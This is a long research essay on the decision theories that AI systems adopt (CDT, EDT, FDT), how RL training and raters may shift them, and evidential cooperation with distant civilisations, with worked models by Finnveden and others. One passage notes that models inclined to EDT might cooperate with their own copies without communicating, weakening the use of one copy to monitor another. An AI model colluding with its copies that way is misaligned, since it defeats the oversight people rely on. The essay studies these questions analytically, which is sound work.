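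Models also overestimated how alike they were. When similarity was measured by how often their answers matched on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, the scores were so low that the models nearly always defected. When each model instead judged similarity from the other's answers and explanations, it usually reported a high similarity, and the models cooperated far more often. Two models might reason alike and still answer hard questions differently, so their own judgements could have some merit. But other agents are likely to take advantage of an agent that cooperates on weak evidence of similarity.

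Models that cannot communicate also have to predict what the other will do. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) examines such prediction when the models' interests partly conflict. In an online discussion of research on superrational leanings, which used GPT-5 as its main example, one commenter doubted that such leanings were enough for different models to cooperate at a distance. This cooperation may also require quite advanced abilities. Others may exploit a model that just expects them to reason as it does and cooperate, and the commenter saw some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable to this.

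Kundu and colleagues' results show how this could happen. GPT 5.4 mini and Gemma 4 answer tests of moral judgement and personality similarly enough to produce a high similarity score. Gemma 4 cooperates when it sees a high score, but GPT 5.4 mini defects whatever the score is, so Gemma 4 would get the worst result in the game despite having the right disposition for cooperating with its equals.

Successful training could also create a problem. Anthropic points out that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which would make it harder to use one copy to monitor another.

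### How reinforcement learning can favour CDT

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to the higher-scoring attempts. Anthropic cites an argument by Alex Mallen that this may encourage CDT, because many such methods select actions that cause a high reward. For example, suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the closed box whenever a model usually takes only that box. If the model occasionally takes both boxes by chance, it finds the closed box full and gets an extra $1,000. Training reinforces taking both boxes until that becomes the model's usual policy and the predictor starts leaving the closed box empty.

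The same thing can happen when a model trains against copies of itself. The experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* used a game in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

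Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer is paired with 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages 7/15, or about 0.47. Each defecting answer is paired with 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 24/15, or 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely. This happens at every mixture of the two, until all 16 answers defect and each scores 0, rather than the 1 each would have scored if all had cooperated.

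The scoring rule, not the game, causes this. If the developer scored each answer against a copy that made the same choice, cooperating would earn 1 and defecting 0, and training would push the model toward cooperating. A developer might choose a scoring rule for cost or convenience without noticing that it affects the model's decision theory.

The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in this way on 32 prompts for 70 steps. Some prompts described rival traders or fishing boats. Others barely looked like games. For example, one asked for a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperating. In a prompt about two market stalls run by the same model, Kimi reasoned early in training that both would make the same choice, so it should hold its price. By the end, it argued that cutting the price was better whatever the other stall did.

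Defecting in these games isn't always a sign of CDT. In some of the prompts, a lone defector gets 10 instead of 2. Two copies that randomise separately then do best if each cooperates about 56% of the time, averaging about 2.5 each, compared with 1 if both always cooperate. An EDT agent could therefore defect often. This is one reason to check a trained model's answers about decision theory as well as its moves in the games.

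A model trained alone might learn something similar. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, argues that AI research mostly builds agents that treat the world as a source of feedback that they don't affect. It argues that a superintelligence built this way would probably not cooperate. Such an agent would have little practice treating its own choice as evidence about other agents' choices.

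### Texts, raters and published principles

Models also pick up views about decision theory from their training data. Standard game theory assumes that separate players choose independently, and textbooks teach that a player should never cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Kimi's reasoning at the end of training is close to this argument. Training data also includes a great deal of text from LessWrong, where many of the logical decision theories were developed and most users favour one-boxing.

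The Kimi researchers found signs that a prompt can bring out one tradition or the other. When they asked the trained model whether it was irrational to cooperate with a twin, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, up from zero before training. When they asked whether LessWrong recommended irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered yes in 20 attempts, the same as before training. Its reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it back to the arguments for cooperation.

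People who rate a model's answers could also influence its decision theory. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks how a developer would implement a chosen decision theory in an AI. Raters might do this by accident. A rater who thinks taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is a mistake will tend to give a low score to an answer that defends it, while a rater with a background in economics might give the same answer a high score.

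Written principles could have a similar effect. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a published constitution and uses passages from it to guide the AI graders that check Claude's conduct. A passage on how Claude should treat its copies could, in principle, be used in training the same way. It is unknown how much such a passage would change Claude's choices in a twin prisoner's dilemma.

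According to *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, different families of models responded in opposite ways to the same instruction about being rational. This would make sense if "rational" means CDT to one family and superrationality to another. A developer therefore can't expect a model to cooperate just because it was told to be rational.

### Training agents to cooperate with similar agents

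Training need not favour defection. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that see a single number measuring how different their policies are, and learn policies that depend on it. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. Each cooperates only if the reported difference is small. If one switches to always defecting, the reported difference rises, the other defects too, and the first gets 1 instead of 2.

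A CDT agent can accept this reasoning, because changing its policy physically changes the number the other player sees. Cooperation here works much as it does between programs that can read each other's code, but the players need to reveal far less. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the score is already fixed when the model chooses, so a CDT agent has no reason to cooperate, however high the score.

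A developer could use this to make AIs cooperate on Earth without first settling which decision theory is right. It would help less with cooperation with distant agents, because nobody can show them a number that changes when our AI's policy changes. The 2022 work conjectures that agents could cooperate with less information, knowing only that similar learning procedures had produced them. A superintelligence might infer something like that about an AI elsewhere, but it would need a non-causal reason to act on the inference.

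The method was also imperfect in its own setting. In a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, the 2022 researchers still hoped for greater and more robust cooperation from the trained agents.

### Do opinions and choices move together?

The Kimi experiment is the best evidence that training a model's choices can change its opinions. The researchers rewarded Kimi's moves in games and never rewarded a philosophical view. When later asked which decision theory was correct, Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often as before, in 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the EDT side to the CDT side and 2 moved the other way. The net shift to CDT alone was about 32% of the answers that had favoured EDT alone.

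So the change spread well beyond the games, but most of the answers that had favoured EDT did not change. The result also comes from one model, in an environment designed to make the effect easy to observe. Ordinary training is unlikely to contain many games against an exact twin, and in more general settings the pressure towards CDT may be weaker and noisier. But companies may use far more than 70 steps of multi-agent training. The researchers think developers might easily override the effect by training for the decision theory they want. They propose having one team try to induce CDT in realistic training while another tries to prevent it.

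There is much less evidence on whether changing a model's opinions changes its choices than on the reverse. In Kundu and colleagues' games, models that cooperated usually gave superrational reasons, and GPT 5.4 mini gave causal reasons and defected. That shows some consistency within a single answer, but not that a model trained to praise FDT would cooperate with its copies. A direct test would train a model only on essays and discussions defending one theory, then have it play games for points. If its opinions changed but its moves didn't, a developer who measured only opinions would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

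Moral training might change a model's choices without changing its decision theory. The Cooperative AI Foundation mentions fine-tuning towards moral decisions and prompts that encourage concern for others as ways to increase cooperation. A model trained this way might cooperate out of concern for the other player's score, even with a CDT agent that is certain to defect.

### Judging arguments that nobody can check

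A model can know what each theory recommends and still not know which to accept. To decide, it has to judge arguments, and no experiment or proof can show whether it judged well. Chi Nguyen, Oesterheld and Cooper have tried to measure this ability without requiring final answers to philosophical questions. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, which announced their first release, explains that rating an argument in its context is easier than establishing who is right. The dataset pairs statements of a position, from one line to many pages long, with critiques that try to refute it. Experts rate each critique on seven criteria, including how strong it is and how central to the position.

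The later version, LMCA, has 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. Epoch AI explains that a model rates the same critiques, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts don't fully agree, even an ideal model would score about 85.

A second test, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's views are consistent. For example, a model that gives a claim a 30% chance of being true in one conversation shouldn't say in another that there is a 40% chance that both that claim and a second one are true. Cooper and colleagues combine the tests into one index, with LMCA counting for 60% and ACCoRD and DTBench's competence questions for 20% each. They put the highest realistic score at about 91. Claude Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6, and scores had risen roughly steadily since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues expect the best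 models to begin approaching LMCA's ceiling in about August 2027.

The gap between 98% on the decision theory questions and these lower overall scores is relevant to whether AIs could choose a decision theory well. A model can work out almost perfectly what CDT and EDT each imply about a case and still be worse than the experts at judging arguments for either theory.

However, the benchmark can't establish that its raters are right. Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and the overlap with other raters shows only that a small group of specialists mostly agree. If they shared a mistaken sympathy for some argument, a model that reproduced it would score higher. The team reduces this risk by leaving the attitude questions out of the index, so a model gets no direct credit for preferring EDT.

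### From language models to a superintelligence

The trend towards EDT and FDT among more capable models is some evidence that intelligence leads to a particular decision theory. But these models are a poor sample of possible minds. They learned from much the same human writing, some may have learned from each other's outputs, and the stronger ones may just be better at recognising which answer a well-informed reader would respect. It would be much stronger evidence if a model that had never seen a discussion of Newcomb's problem also came to favour one-boxing as it became more capable. The Kimi result counts somewhat against convergence, since a short period of training moved a capable model's opinions towards CDT without making it noticeably less intelligent.

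The behavioural tests also give models information that a superintelligence reasoning about distant agents would have to work out for itself. In Kundu and colleagues' games, the model is told that another player exists, what the game is and how similar the two players are. Current models are willing to accept a score based on coin tosses, which suggests that they would be bad at working this out, though greater capability might correct this kind of mistake.

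The tests measure a model at the end of training, in conversations where it can't alter itself, so they don't show whether its views on decision theory would last. An AI that mildly favored CDT and could rewrite its own code might turn itself into a Son-of-CDT agent, or it might reconsider the arguments and abandon CDT before doing anything irreversible. Nobody has tested which is more likely. An experiment would need a model that could reflect at length and then change how it makes decisions.

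Developers can already learn something more limited but still useful by comparing a model's attitudes and choices before and after each stage of training. This can show them whether a stage they added for some other purpose is making the model more certain of CDT. They would want to know this during training if the model's final decision theory depends on its starting point.

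## How much is cooperation with distant agents worth compared with alignment?

Even if developers can influence how an AI treats distant agents, doing so takes time away from giving the AI good values. Very few people have tried to quantify this trade-off. Finnveden made the most explicit attempt in 2023, with a model of how much more we should care about benefits to distant civilisations once we accept the reasoning behind ECL.

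### Finnveden's model

Suppose we can either benefit our own values by *x* units or benefit the values of a randomly chosen distant civilisation by 1 unit. Finnveden is thinking of choices such as whether to put slightly more effort into alignment or into making AIs cooperative towards distant civilisations in case the AIs turn out misaligned.

Even without ECL, the second option is worth something to us, because other civilisations may want some of the same things. Let *v* be the overlap between a civilisation's values and ours, where 1 means we care as much about benefits to its values as about benefits to our own, and 0 means we don't care about them at all. Let *f* be the average of *v* across all civilisations. Benefiting a random civilisation by 1 unit is worth *f* to us, so without ECL we should help ourselves if *x* is greater than *f*.

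With ECL, our choice is also evidence about what others choose. If we help ourselves, we should expect more civilisations to help themselves, which is good for us only to the extent that they share our values. If we help a random civilisation, we should expect more civilisations to do the same, and each time one does, it is worth *f* to us, whatever that civilisation wants.

Suppose there are ten million distant civilisations, of which two million share our values completely and eight million don't share them at all, so *f* is 0.2. Suppose also that our choice has a 3% chance of carrying over to each civilisation that shares our values and a 1% chance of carrying over to each of the others. Helping ourselves is then evidence that 60,000 more civilisations with our values help themselves, which is worth 60,000*x* to us. Helping a random civilisation is evidence that 140,000 more civilisations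 do the same, 60,000 with our values and 80,000 without, which is worth 140,000 × 0.2, or 28,000. We should therefore help ourselves only if *x* is more than about 0.47. Without ECL the threshold was 0.2, so ECL has made benefits to a random civilisation about 2.3 times as valuable relative to benefits to ourselves.

For the general case, let *a* be our average acausal influence on other civilisations, weighted by how far their values overlap with ours, and let *b* be the average weighted by how far they don't. We should help ourselves if

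*x* > *f* + (1 − *f*)(*b*/*a*).

Dividing the right-hand side by *f* gives the boost from ECL:

boost = 1 + (*b*/*a*)(1 − *f*)/*f*.

The answer depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*. It would be the same if our influence on every civilisation were a thousand times weaker, as long as there were still enough civilisations for their choices to matter far more than our own.

Finnveden guesses that *f* is about 18%. He thinks there is a one-third chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, such as wanting as much pleasure as possible, and that a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values would then want the same thing. If his values turn out to be complicated instead, he would care about benefits to other civilisations 10% as much as benefits to his own. He feels "pretty clueless" about *b*/*a* and guesses a third. The table shows how the result changes with other inputs.

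| Average overlap (*f*) | Relative influence (*b*/*a*) | Help ourselves if *x* exceeds | Boost from ECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1/3 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
| 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.05 |
| 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.34 | 34 |

He calls his inputs terrible and suspects that with more thought he would end up with a boost between 1.5 and 10. The upper part of that range requires an *f* below his guess of 0.18, which limits the boost to 5.6 even if we influence everyone equally. The last row also shows why a large boost can mislead. Someone who initially cares almost nothing about aliens' values ends up caring 34 times as much as before, but still only a third as much as they care about their own.

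Finnveden leaves civilisations with purely local values and those run by misaligned AIs out of the model, assuming that our choices are no evidence about theirs. He thinks that including the AI-run civilisations would at most double the value of helping distant civilisations, because he doesn't expect them to be much more numerous than the others and the case for a correlation with them is weaker. He also assumes that other civilisations face a choice much like ours, with a similar *x*, and admits that this is a bit shaky.

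### A multiplier without a baseline

Finnveden deliberately doesn't estimate how valuable it is to benefit distant civilisations before accounting for ECL, so the boost he attributes to ECL multiplies an unknown number. His model also doesn't specify how many civilisations an AI's conduct might affect or by what means.

With his best guesses, ECL changes which option we should choose only if *x* is between 0.18 and 0.45, where *x* is the good an hour of alignment work does for our own values divided by the good an hour of cooperation work does for a random civilisation. Nobody has a good estimate of *x*. If it is 0.3, ECL changes the better choice from alignment to cooperation. If it is 5, alignment is better with or without ECL, and if it is 0.05, cooperation is.

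*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), Nguyen and Aldred's answers to common objections, reports a direct comparison by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. He guessed that working out what ECL recommends and building a suitable AI might be 20% as good as building an aligned one, with a fair chance that the true figure is close to 0% or 100%. He also guessed that this might be 20% as tractable as alignment, which gives a product of 4%. He thought ECL might add value in other ways too, and put the total at 5–10% of the value of alignment. To make the comparison precise, he imagined one angel revealing all the answers relevant to ECL and another revealing all those relevant to alignment. He later said both 20% figures seemed too low. If each were 40%, their product would be 16%.

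Nguyen and Aldred report Oesterheld's estimate that if he and everyone in a similar position act on ECL, his values gain about as much as they would if the people in that group who share his values had 1.5 to 5 times the resources. This is a reason for him to cooperate, but it doesn't measure how much an hour of a developer's work on an AI's decision theory would achieve.

Alignment remains important under all of these estimates. Finnveden doubts that ECL lowers the value of preventing misalignment by more than half. ECL may also lower the value of the main alternative, which for people focused on the far future is preventing extinction from causes other than AI. If humans died out, aliens would eventually settle some of the space we would have used, and ECL gives us a reason to care about what they want. Finnveden estimates that aliens would never reach about a third of the space we could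 reach before them, and that there is roughly a one-in-three chance that intelligent life would not evolve again on Earth. On average, then, only about a tenth of our space would stay empty. Even if we cared about aliens' values as much as our own, ECL would make preventing such extinctions at most ten times less valuable, and he expects the real reduction to be less than half. Since ECL counts against both kinds of work, its effects on their ranking partly cancel out.

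### Do agents who choose as we do want what we want?

People disagree most about the size of *b*/*a*. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, *b*/*a* is small, and following ECL mostly means doing what we would have done anyway.

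A detailed argument for this conclusion starts from how similar two agents must be for one's choice to be evidence about the other's. Besides accepting the same decision theory, they must draw similar conclusions from similar evidence and have seen evidence that points them the same way. Even two versions of one person can fail to meet these conditions. For example, if Alice is open to ECL, whether an argument for it convinces her might depend on her mood or on who presents it, so she could reach one conclusion on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday.

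If two agents do meet all these conditions, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. Likewise, Alice's choice after lunch is more likely to match the one she would have made before lunch than the choice of a stranger in another galaxy who also accepts ECL. But origins shape values too, so the agents whose choices match Alice's will mostly want what she wants. Any who want something else must have come to resemble her by an unusual route. Their values may be nothing like those of aliens in general, and she has no practical way to find out what they are. If she guesses, she will probably use her resources on things that none of them care about.

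The comparison with animals seems to demand too much similarity, because ECL only requires Alice's choice to be weak evidence about one abstract decision that distant agents make. Strangers may also vastly outnumber near-copies. Suppose one in a million of the agents who share Alice's values is a near-copy that always chooses as she does. If her influence on every other agent, whatever its values, is just 0.001%, *b*/*a* is still about 0.9, because the many weak correlations together outweigh the few strong ones. If that influence is a thousand times weaker, *b*/*a* falls to about 0.01. The ratio therefore depends on whether her influence on strangers is merely small or practically zero. The argument from common origins shows that it is smaller than her influence on near-copies, but not that it is small enough to make *b*/*a* low.

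Finnveden considers a related case among humans. Some people who care about the far future mainly want to create a great deal of happiness, and others mainly want to prevent suffering. He asks how strongly one person's decision to help the other group's values suggests that distant members of that group do the same in return. The argument for cooperating is nearly identical whichever values you hold, so your decision might be equally strong evidence about both groups. But it is mostly evidence about people especially like you, and sharing your values may be part of that likeness. Finnveden concludes that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. In his model, a *b*/*a* of 0.1 gives a boost of about 1.5, the bottom of his range. The 10% is a minimum for humans, and he has no comparable evidence about aliens.

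The difficulty of predicting others' values doesn't change *b*/*a*, but it makes the 1 unit of benefit harder to deliver. A project that tried to give aliens something specific might succeed one time in a hundred. Nguyen and Aldred therefore recommend taking actions that would suit a wide range of agents, such as making AIs cooperative, and leaving the details to people who know more.

It can be hard to say whom to help even when everyone's values are known. Nguyen and Aldred imagine that Alice's choice influences Bob's, Bob's influences Charlie's and Charlie's influences Alice's. They think Alice should help Charlie, who influences her, rather than Bob, whom she influences. If she adopts the policy of helping whoever influences her, that is evidence that Bob follows the same policy and so helps her.

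### A commitment that very different agents could share

Correlation also requires the agents to face choices similar enough that one agent's options can be matched to another's. Suppose a distant agent can pay $1 to give us $10, while we can transfer any amount to it at face value. It isn't clear whether sending $1, $3 or $5 corresponds to its choice to pay. The two sides may not even agree about what counts as doing nothing. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works out when two groups facing very different decisions can still both gain. Nguyen and Aldred know of unpublished work arguing that agents' options differ enough to make ECL irrelevant.

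Nguyen and Aldred reply that agents can cooperate at a more abstract level. A human, an alien and an AI may have no concrete options in common, but each could commit to doing its best from now on for the combined values of all the agents it cooperates with through ECL. Nguyen and Aldred are optimistic that this commitment would occur naturally to very different agents, that they could make it, and that their positions are similar enough when they decide whether to. One agent's commitment would then be evidence that the others commit too, even if their later actions are very different.

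One reader of their answers doubts that humans can make such a commitment. Suppose you sincerely intend to help many different values, and a year later you get the chance to do so by giving up some of what you value yourself. You might well go ahead, but that decision seems to be evidence about others who face the same kind of concrete opportunity, not about everyone who once considered the abstract commitment. You could try to bind yourself now, for example by spending your time among people with other values until you come to share them. However, this might be hard to undo if the argument for it turned out to be wrong, and few aliens would be deciding whether to do anything like it. The reader notes that an idealised agent could instead adopt new values that revert if it finds a mistake in the argument.

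Neither this reply nor the objection to it does much to weaken the argument from common origins. Dissimilar agents' decisions can correlate more easily when they face the same abstract choice, but Alice might still be more likely to make the commitment on a day when she has slept well. Whether aliens make it could depend on equally accidental features of their minds.

### Humans, early AIs and superintelligences

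DiGiovanni applies his scepticism to humans and early AIs, and says it probably extends to advanced superintelligences. Both cases matter because ECL can affect developers' priorities in two ways. It may give humans a reason to care about distant civilisations' values, which Finnveden's boost measures, and it may determine what a superintelligence does with its resources, which is the subject of acausal dominance.

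If the objection holds only for humans, Finnveden's boost is close to 1, but acausal dominance could still be true. Developers would then have ordinary reasons to care how their AI deals with distant agents, since they might gain from its trades, as they do in the earlier two-region example. If the objection also holds for superintelligences, ECL would hardly change what they do, and the case for acausal dominance would have to depend on agents predicting one another.

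The parts of the argument that depend on human weaknesses don't apply as well to a superintelligence. It needn't change its mind for trivial reasons, and it could make the binding conditional commitment that people find so difficult. It might also have enough computing power to estimate what other agents want. And if there are only a few very good ways to reason, AIs with very different makers might all end up using one of them, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes. The argument from common origins treats this kind of convergence as rare.

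Greater intelligence could also weaken correlations, since knowing what distant agents do can destroy the correlation with them. Two superintelligences may have changed themselves so differently that they have less in common than their makers did. So DiGiovanni's "probably" is hard to confirm or dismiss. He has since written that his case basically holds up, but that he doesn't consider the subject especially important compared with others.

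Finnveden's formula can also describe an AI's choice. An AI with very unusual values has an *f* near zero, so its threshold is close to *b*/*a*. If *b*/*a* is a third, the AI should help others whenever it can produce more than three times as much for them as for itself, and if *b*/*a* is 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Opportunities of the second kind might exist, for instance where sparing a civilisation would take almost none of the AI's resources, but they would probably be too few to determine most of what the AI does.

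### Correlations that nobody can check

The ratio *b*/*a* may have no correct value for better research to find. EDT uses an agent's own conditional probabilities, such as how likely it thinks Bob is to cooperate if it cooperates. If the agent defects, it never finds out whether that probability was reasonable.

Mathematical predictions, by contrast, can be checked. If two AIs disagree about the next digit of a long calculation, they can finish the calculation, and whichever is repeatedly wrong has a reason to change its methods. Powerful AIs should therefore come to agree about mathematics. But they could be equally good at predicting which statements are true and still disagree about what would have followed from choices nobody made.

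Suppose Alice and Bob are AIs that can read each other's code, but the code is too complicated for either to predict the other with certainty. Alice considers committing to cooperate. Her rules of thumb, which have served her well in mathematics, suggest that Bob would respond badly, so she doesn't commit. Bob's equally successful rules suggest that he would have cooperated in return. Both lose out, but because Alice never committed, neither prediction was tested. Neither AI has a reason to change its rules, so the same thing could happen every time they meet.

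Agents that meet repeatedly might escape this by occasionally cooperating to see what happens, although random experiments could also disrupt cooperation that was working. Distant agents can't try this because they never observe each other's responses. Talking might not help even nearby agents, since Bob has to interpret Alice's promise using the same rules of thumb that made him disagree with her.

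Whether this would stop superintelligences from cooperating depends on how similarly they reason. If a few methods are by far the most efficient for reasoning about anything complicated, all superintelligences may use them and so agree about correlations too. The researcher who raised the problem is mildly optimistic and puts the chance that it prevents superintelligences from coordinating at about 20%. This estimate assumes that coordination is all they are trying to achieve, and it ignores other obstacles such as commitment races.

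Besides values, decision theory and bargaining, a developer could therefore also shape how strongly an AI thinks it is correlated with distant agents. Two AIs could both follow EDT and want the same things, yet one might regard distant agents as near-twins and the other as strangers. Training could push an AI towards either view without anyone intending it, and neither mathematics nor experience would necessarily correct the result. If one AI thinks a distant civilisation is 0.1% correlated with it and another thinks the figure is 10%, there may be no mistake to correct, unlike in the case of the language models that accepted similarity scores based on coin tosses.

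### Deep uncertainty about distant effects

A more general worry is that we have no idea whether our acausal effects are good or bad. If our choices are evidence about what happens throughout an enormous universe, they may also be evidence about agents and events too strange for us to imagine. Helping other civilisations could then be harmful by our own values.

Nguyen and Aldred reply that this problem isn't specific to ECL. If acausal influence is real, a campaign to improve conditions on farms also has unknown distant effects, whether or not we consider them. They also consider someone who acts as if the universe were small because she can only tell what to do if it is. They are uncomfortable with this because always assuming whatever makes decisions easier would lead to many other odd conclusions.

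A comment on a second copy, *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, shows how such uncertainty can spread to the whole estimate. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that acausal influence is real. If it is, an action's value could be anywhere between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹, and you have no basis for choosing a figure in that range. If it isn't, the action is worth 10²⁰. The action's expected value is then somewhere between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰, so you can't say whether it is positive, even though you are 90% sure that the action has no acausal effects and would be good.

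Alignment work has the same problem, so this is no reason to favour it over cooperation work. But it makes Finnveden's boost less informative. A factor of 2.5 is useful if we roughly know the value it multiplies, but if that value might be negative, the boost could make things worse. Finnveden's examples are meant to be ones that nearly any civilisation would welcome, such as AIs that look for mutually beneficial deals. People still disagree about whether helping a misaligned AI cooperate would be good overall.

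### The evidentialist's wager

These considerations may matter even to someone who thinks CDT is probably right. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist should usually do what EDT recommends even if she has much more confidence in CDT.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The open box holds one dose. The closed box holds ten if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected you to take only the closed box, and none otherwise. According to EDT, taking only the closed box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. According to CDT, taking both saves one more life. If you are 1% confident in EDT and 99% confident in CDT, and you weight the stakes by your confidence, the weighted advantage is 0.088 lives for taking one box and 0.99 for taking both,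 so you should take both.

Now suppose that many other people and aliens face similar choices, and that your taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do so. This doesn't change the stakes under CDT, but under EDT every hundred of them add as much to the stakes as your own choice does. With 1,025 of them, EDT's stakes are 11.25 times as large as before, which makes the two options equally good. With any more, you should take one box. MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative, since by one estimate Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

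The argument depends on caring about lives wherever they are saved, not on altruism itself. An AI that wanted paperclips everywhere could reason the same way, as in the earlier case of an AI that gave EDT a 1% chance of being right.

The most disputed step is weighting the two theories' stakes. MacAskill and colleagues support it with two cases. In one, taking both boxes gains you a stick of gum according to CDT, while taking one saves a million lives according to EDT. In the other, the stakes are reversed. Most people are drawn to taking one box in the first case and both in the second, which makes sense if they are hedging between the theories. MacAskill and colleagues also ran a study in which people took one box more often when EDT's stakes were higher.

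Stakes are hard to compare across moral theories because the theories value different things. Comparing them between EDT and CDT is easier, since the two can assign the same value to each outcome and differ only in the probabilities they use. The comparison sometimes favours CDT. Suppose that, according to CDT, taking both boxes gains $10,000 for charity. Your evil twin always chooses as you do, and he gives half as much as you to a cause that exactly undoes the charity's work. His choice cuts EDT's stakes from $9,600 to $4,800 and leaves CDT's unchanged.

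MacAskill and colleagues admit that hedging between decision theories leads to a regress. Anyone unsure which theory is right should also be unsure whether to hedge, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. They call this a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. They also assume that agents who tend to choose as you do outnumber those who tend to choose the opposite.

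The wager also doesn't by itself justify cooperating with agents whose values differ from ours. Everyone in the Newcomb case wants to save lives, so the wager only has to show that our choice matters on a much larger scale. It increases the importance of our influence on agents who share our values and on those who don't by the same factor, so the ratio *b*/*a* stays the same. If that ratio is 0.01, someone who accepts the wager should follow EDT but will still mostly pursue her own values.

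### Does this give tiny probabilities too much weight?

The wager can work with far less than one per cent confidence in EDT if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many correlated agents. MacAskill and colleagues consider one way of comparing infinite worlds, which looks at larger and larger regions around the agent. They find that on this method any confidence in EDT above zero, even one in a trillion, is enough to require following it. They note that the method has a drawback, because it can rank one world above another even though both contain the same people with the same welfare, just in different places.

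Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets very unlikely but enormous stakes dominate decisions. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) argues that weighting moral theories by their probability and stakes inherits this problem from ordinary expected-value reasoning. The wager weights decision theories in the same way. One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that avoiding fanaticism is worse than accepting it, because it means either ranking similar gambles inconsistently or giving minute differences in probability absurd importance. Avoiding fanaticism can also make what we should do now depend on events in ancient Egypt that our choice doesn't affect.

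Nguyen and Aldred agree that someone who is nearly certain of CDT and takes ECL seriously only because of the wager is being fanatical, but they don't think anyone should be that certain. They also use an example from Oesterheld to distinguish a small chance of influencing each agent from a small chance of influencing anyone. If a box holds a million balls and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, you can be almost sure that it contains many blue balls. Similarly, someone with a small chance of influencing each of a vast number of agents can be almost sure of influencing many of them.

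However, the objection from common origins casts doubt on this independence. If it is right, our influence on strangers with different values is practically zero in every case, so the chance that it is wrong applies to all the cases together rather than to each one independently. Suppose Alice, who has one near-copy per million agents who share her values, is 99.9% sure that her influence on everyone else is negligible, and gives a 0.1% chance to its being 1%. That unlikely possibility accounts for most of her expected influence, so *b*/*a* comes out at about 0.9, and she would be cooperating with aliens because of a view she considers almost certainly false.

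Finnveden cites a blog post in which Treutlein bets on higher correlations in this way. A reader objected that the bet is on influencing agents who aren't exact copies of us but might still share our values. If they do, more influence would increase *a* without changing *b*, and Alice would have no new reason to help anyone else.

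## Can the choice of decision theory be left to later, wiser AIs?

Estimates of the value of cooperating with distant agents depend on unsettled philosophical questions. Developers could concentrate on alignment and leave those questions to an aligned superintelligence that reasons better than anyone alive and can take its time deciding how to treat distant agents. This plan fails if an AI does something irreversible before it answers the questions, or if trying to answer them does harm.

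A developer who doesn't know which decision theory is right could still teach an AI the one she favours. She could instead make the AI better at reasoning about such questions and let it reach its own conclusion. She could keep it undecided and deferential, like the "decision-theoretically corrigible" AI described earlier. Or she could stop early systems from acting on conclusions about distant agents, or from studying such agents at all.

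Nguyen would like future AIs to cooperate with distant agents, but regards teaching them a particular decision theory as a last resort. Nobody knows which theory is correct, whether any is, or what all the consequences of each would be. Nguyen thinks that improving AIs' philosophical reasoning in general would achieve more if it worked, but would probably be technically harder.

### Letting the AI do the philosophy

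Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, wants to make sure that an AI is good at philosophy and then have it solve decision theory before it decides whether or how to cooperate with distant agents. When Nguyen and Aldred proposed getting AIs to practise ECL, he answered that decision theory has too many open problems, and is advancing too slowly, for people to specify in time a theory they would trust with such important decisions. Nguyen agreed with much of this, and cited a lack of exciting ideas for influencing AIs as one reason for not being fully committed to the work.

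Dai compares finding a correct decision theory to factoring a large number, where it is easier to look for a good algorithm than to hunt for the factors by hand. The algorithm here would be a method of doing philosophy. He adds that nobody can certify that a decision theory or such a method has no flaws, because nobody has a definition of a flaw, and the definition could be flawed too. But he suspects that the method only has to be roughly right, because an AI that uses it will go on to find and fix the method's remaining mistakes. His evidence is that people don't follow anything close to a correct decision theory, yet may do philosophy well enough to reach one eventually. That is optimistic, since people have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years.

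He also sees a serious risk that an AI would do the philosophy badly. He worries less about it choosing CDT than about it making a subtler mistake, such as losing a commitment race because it spent too long simulating its rival.

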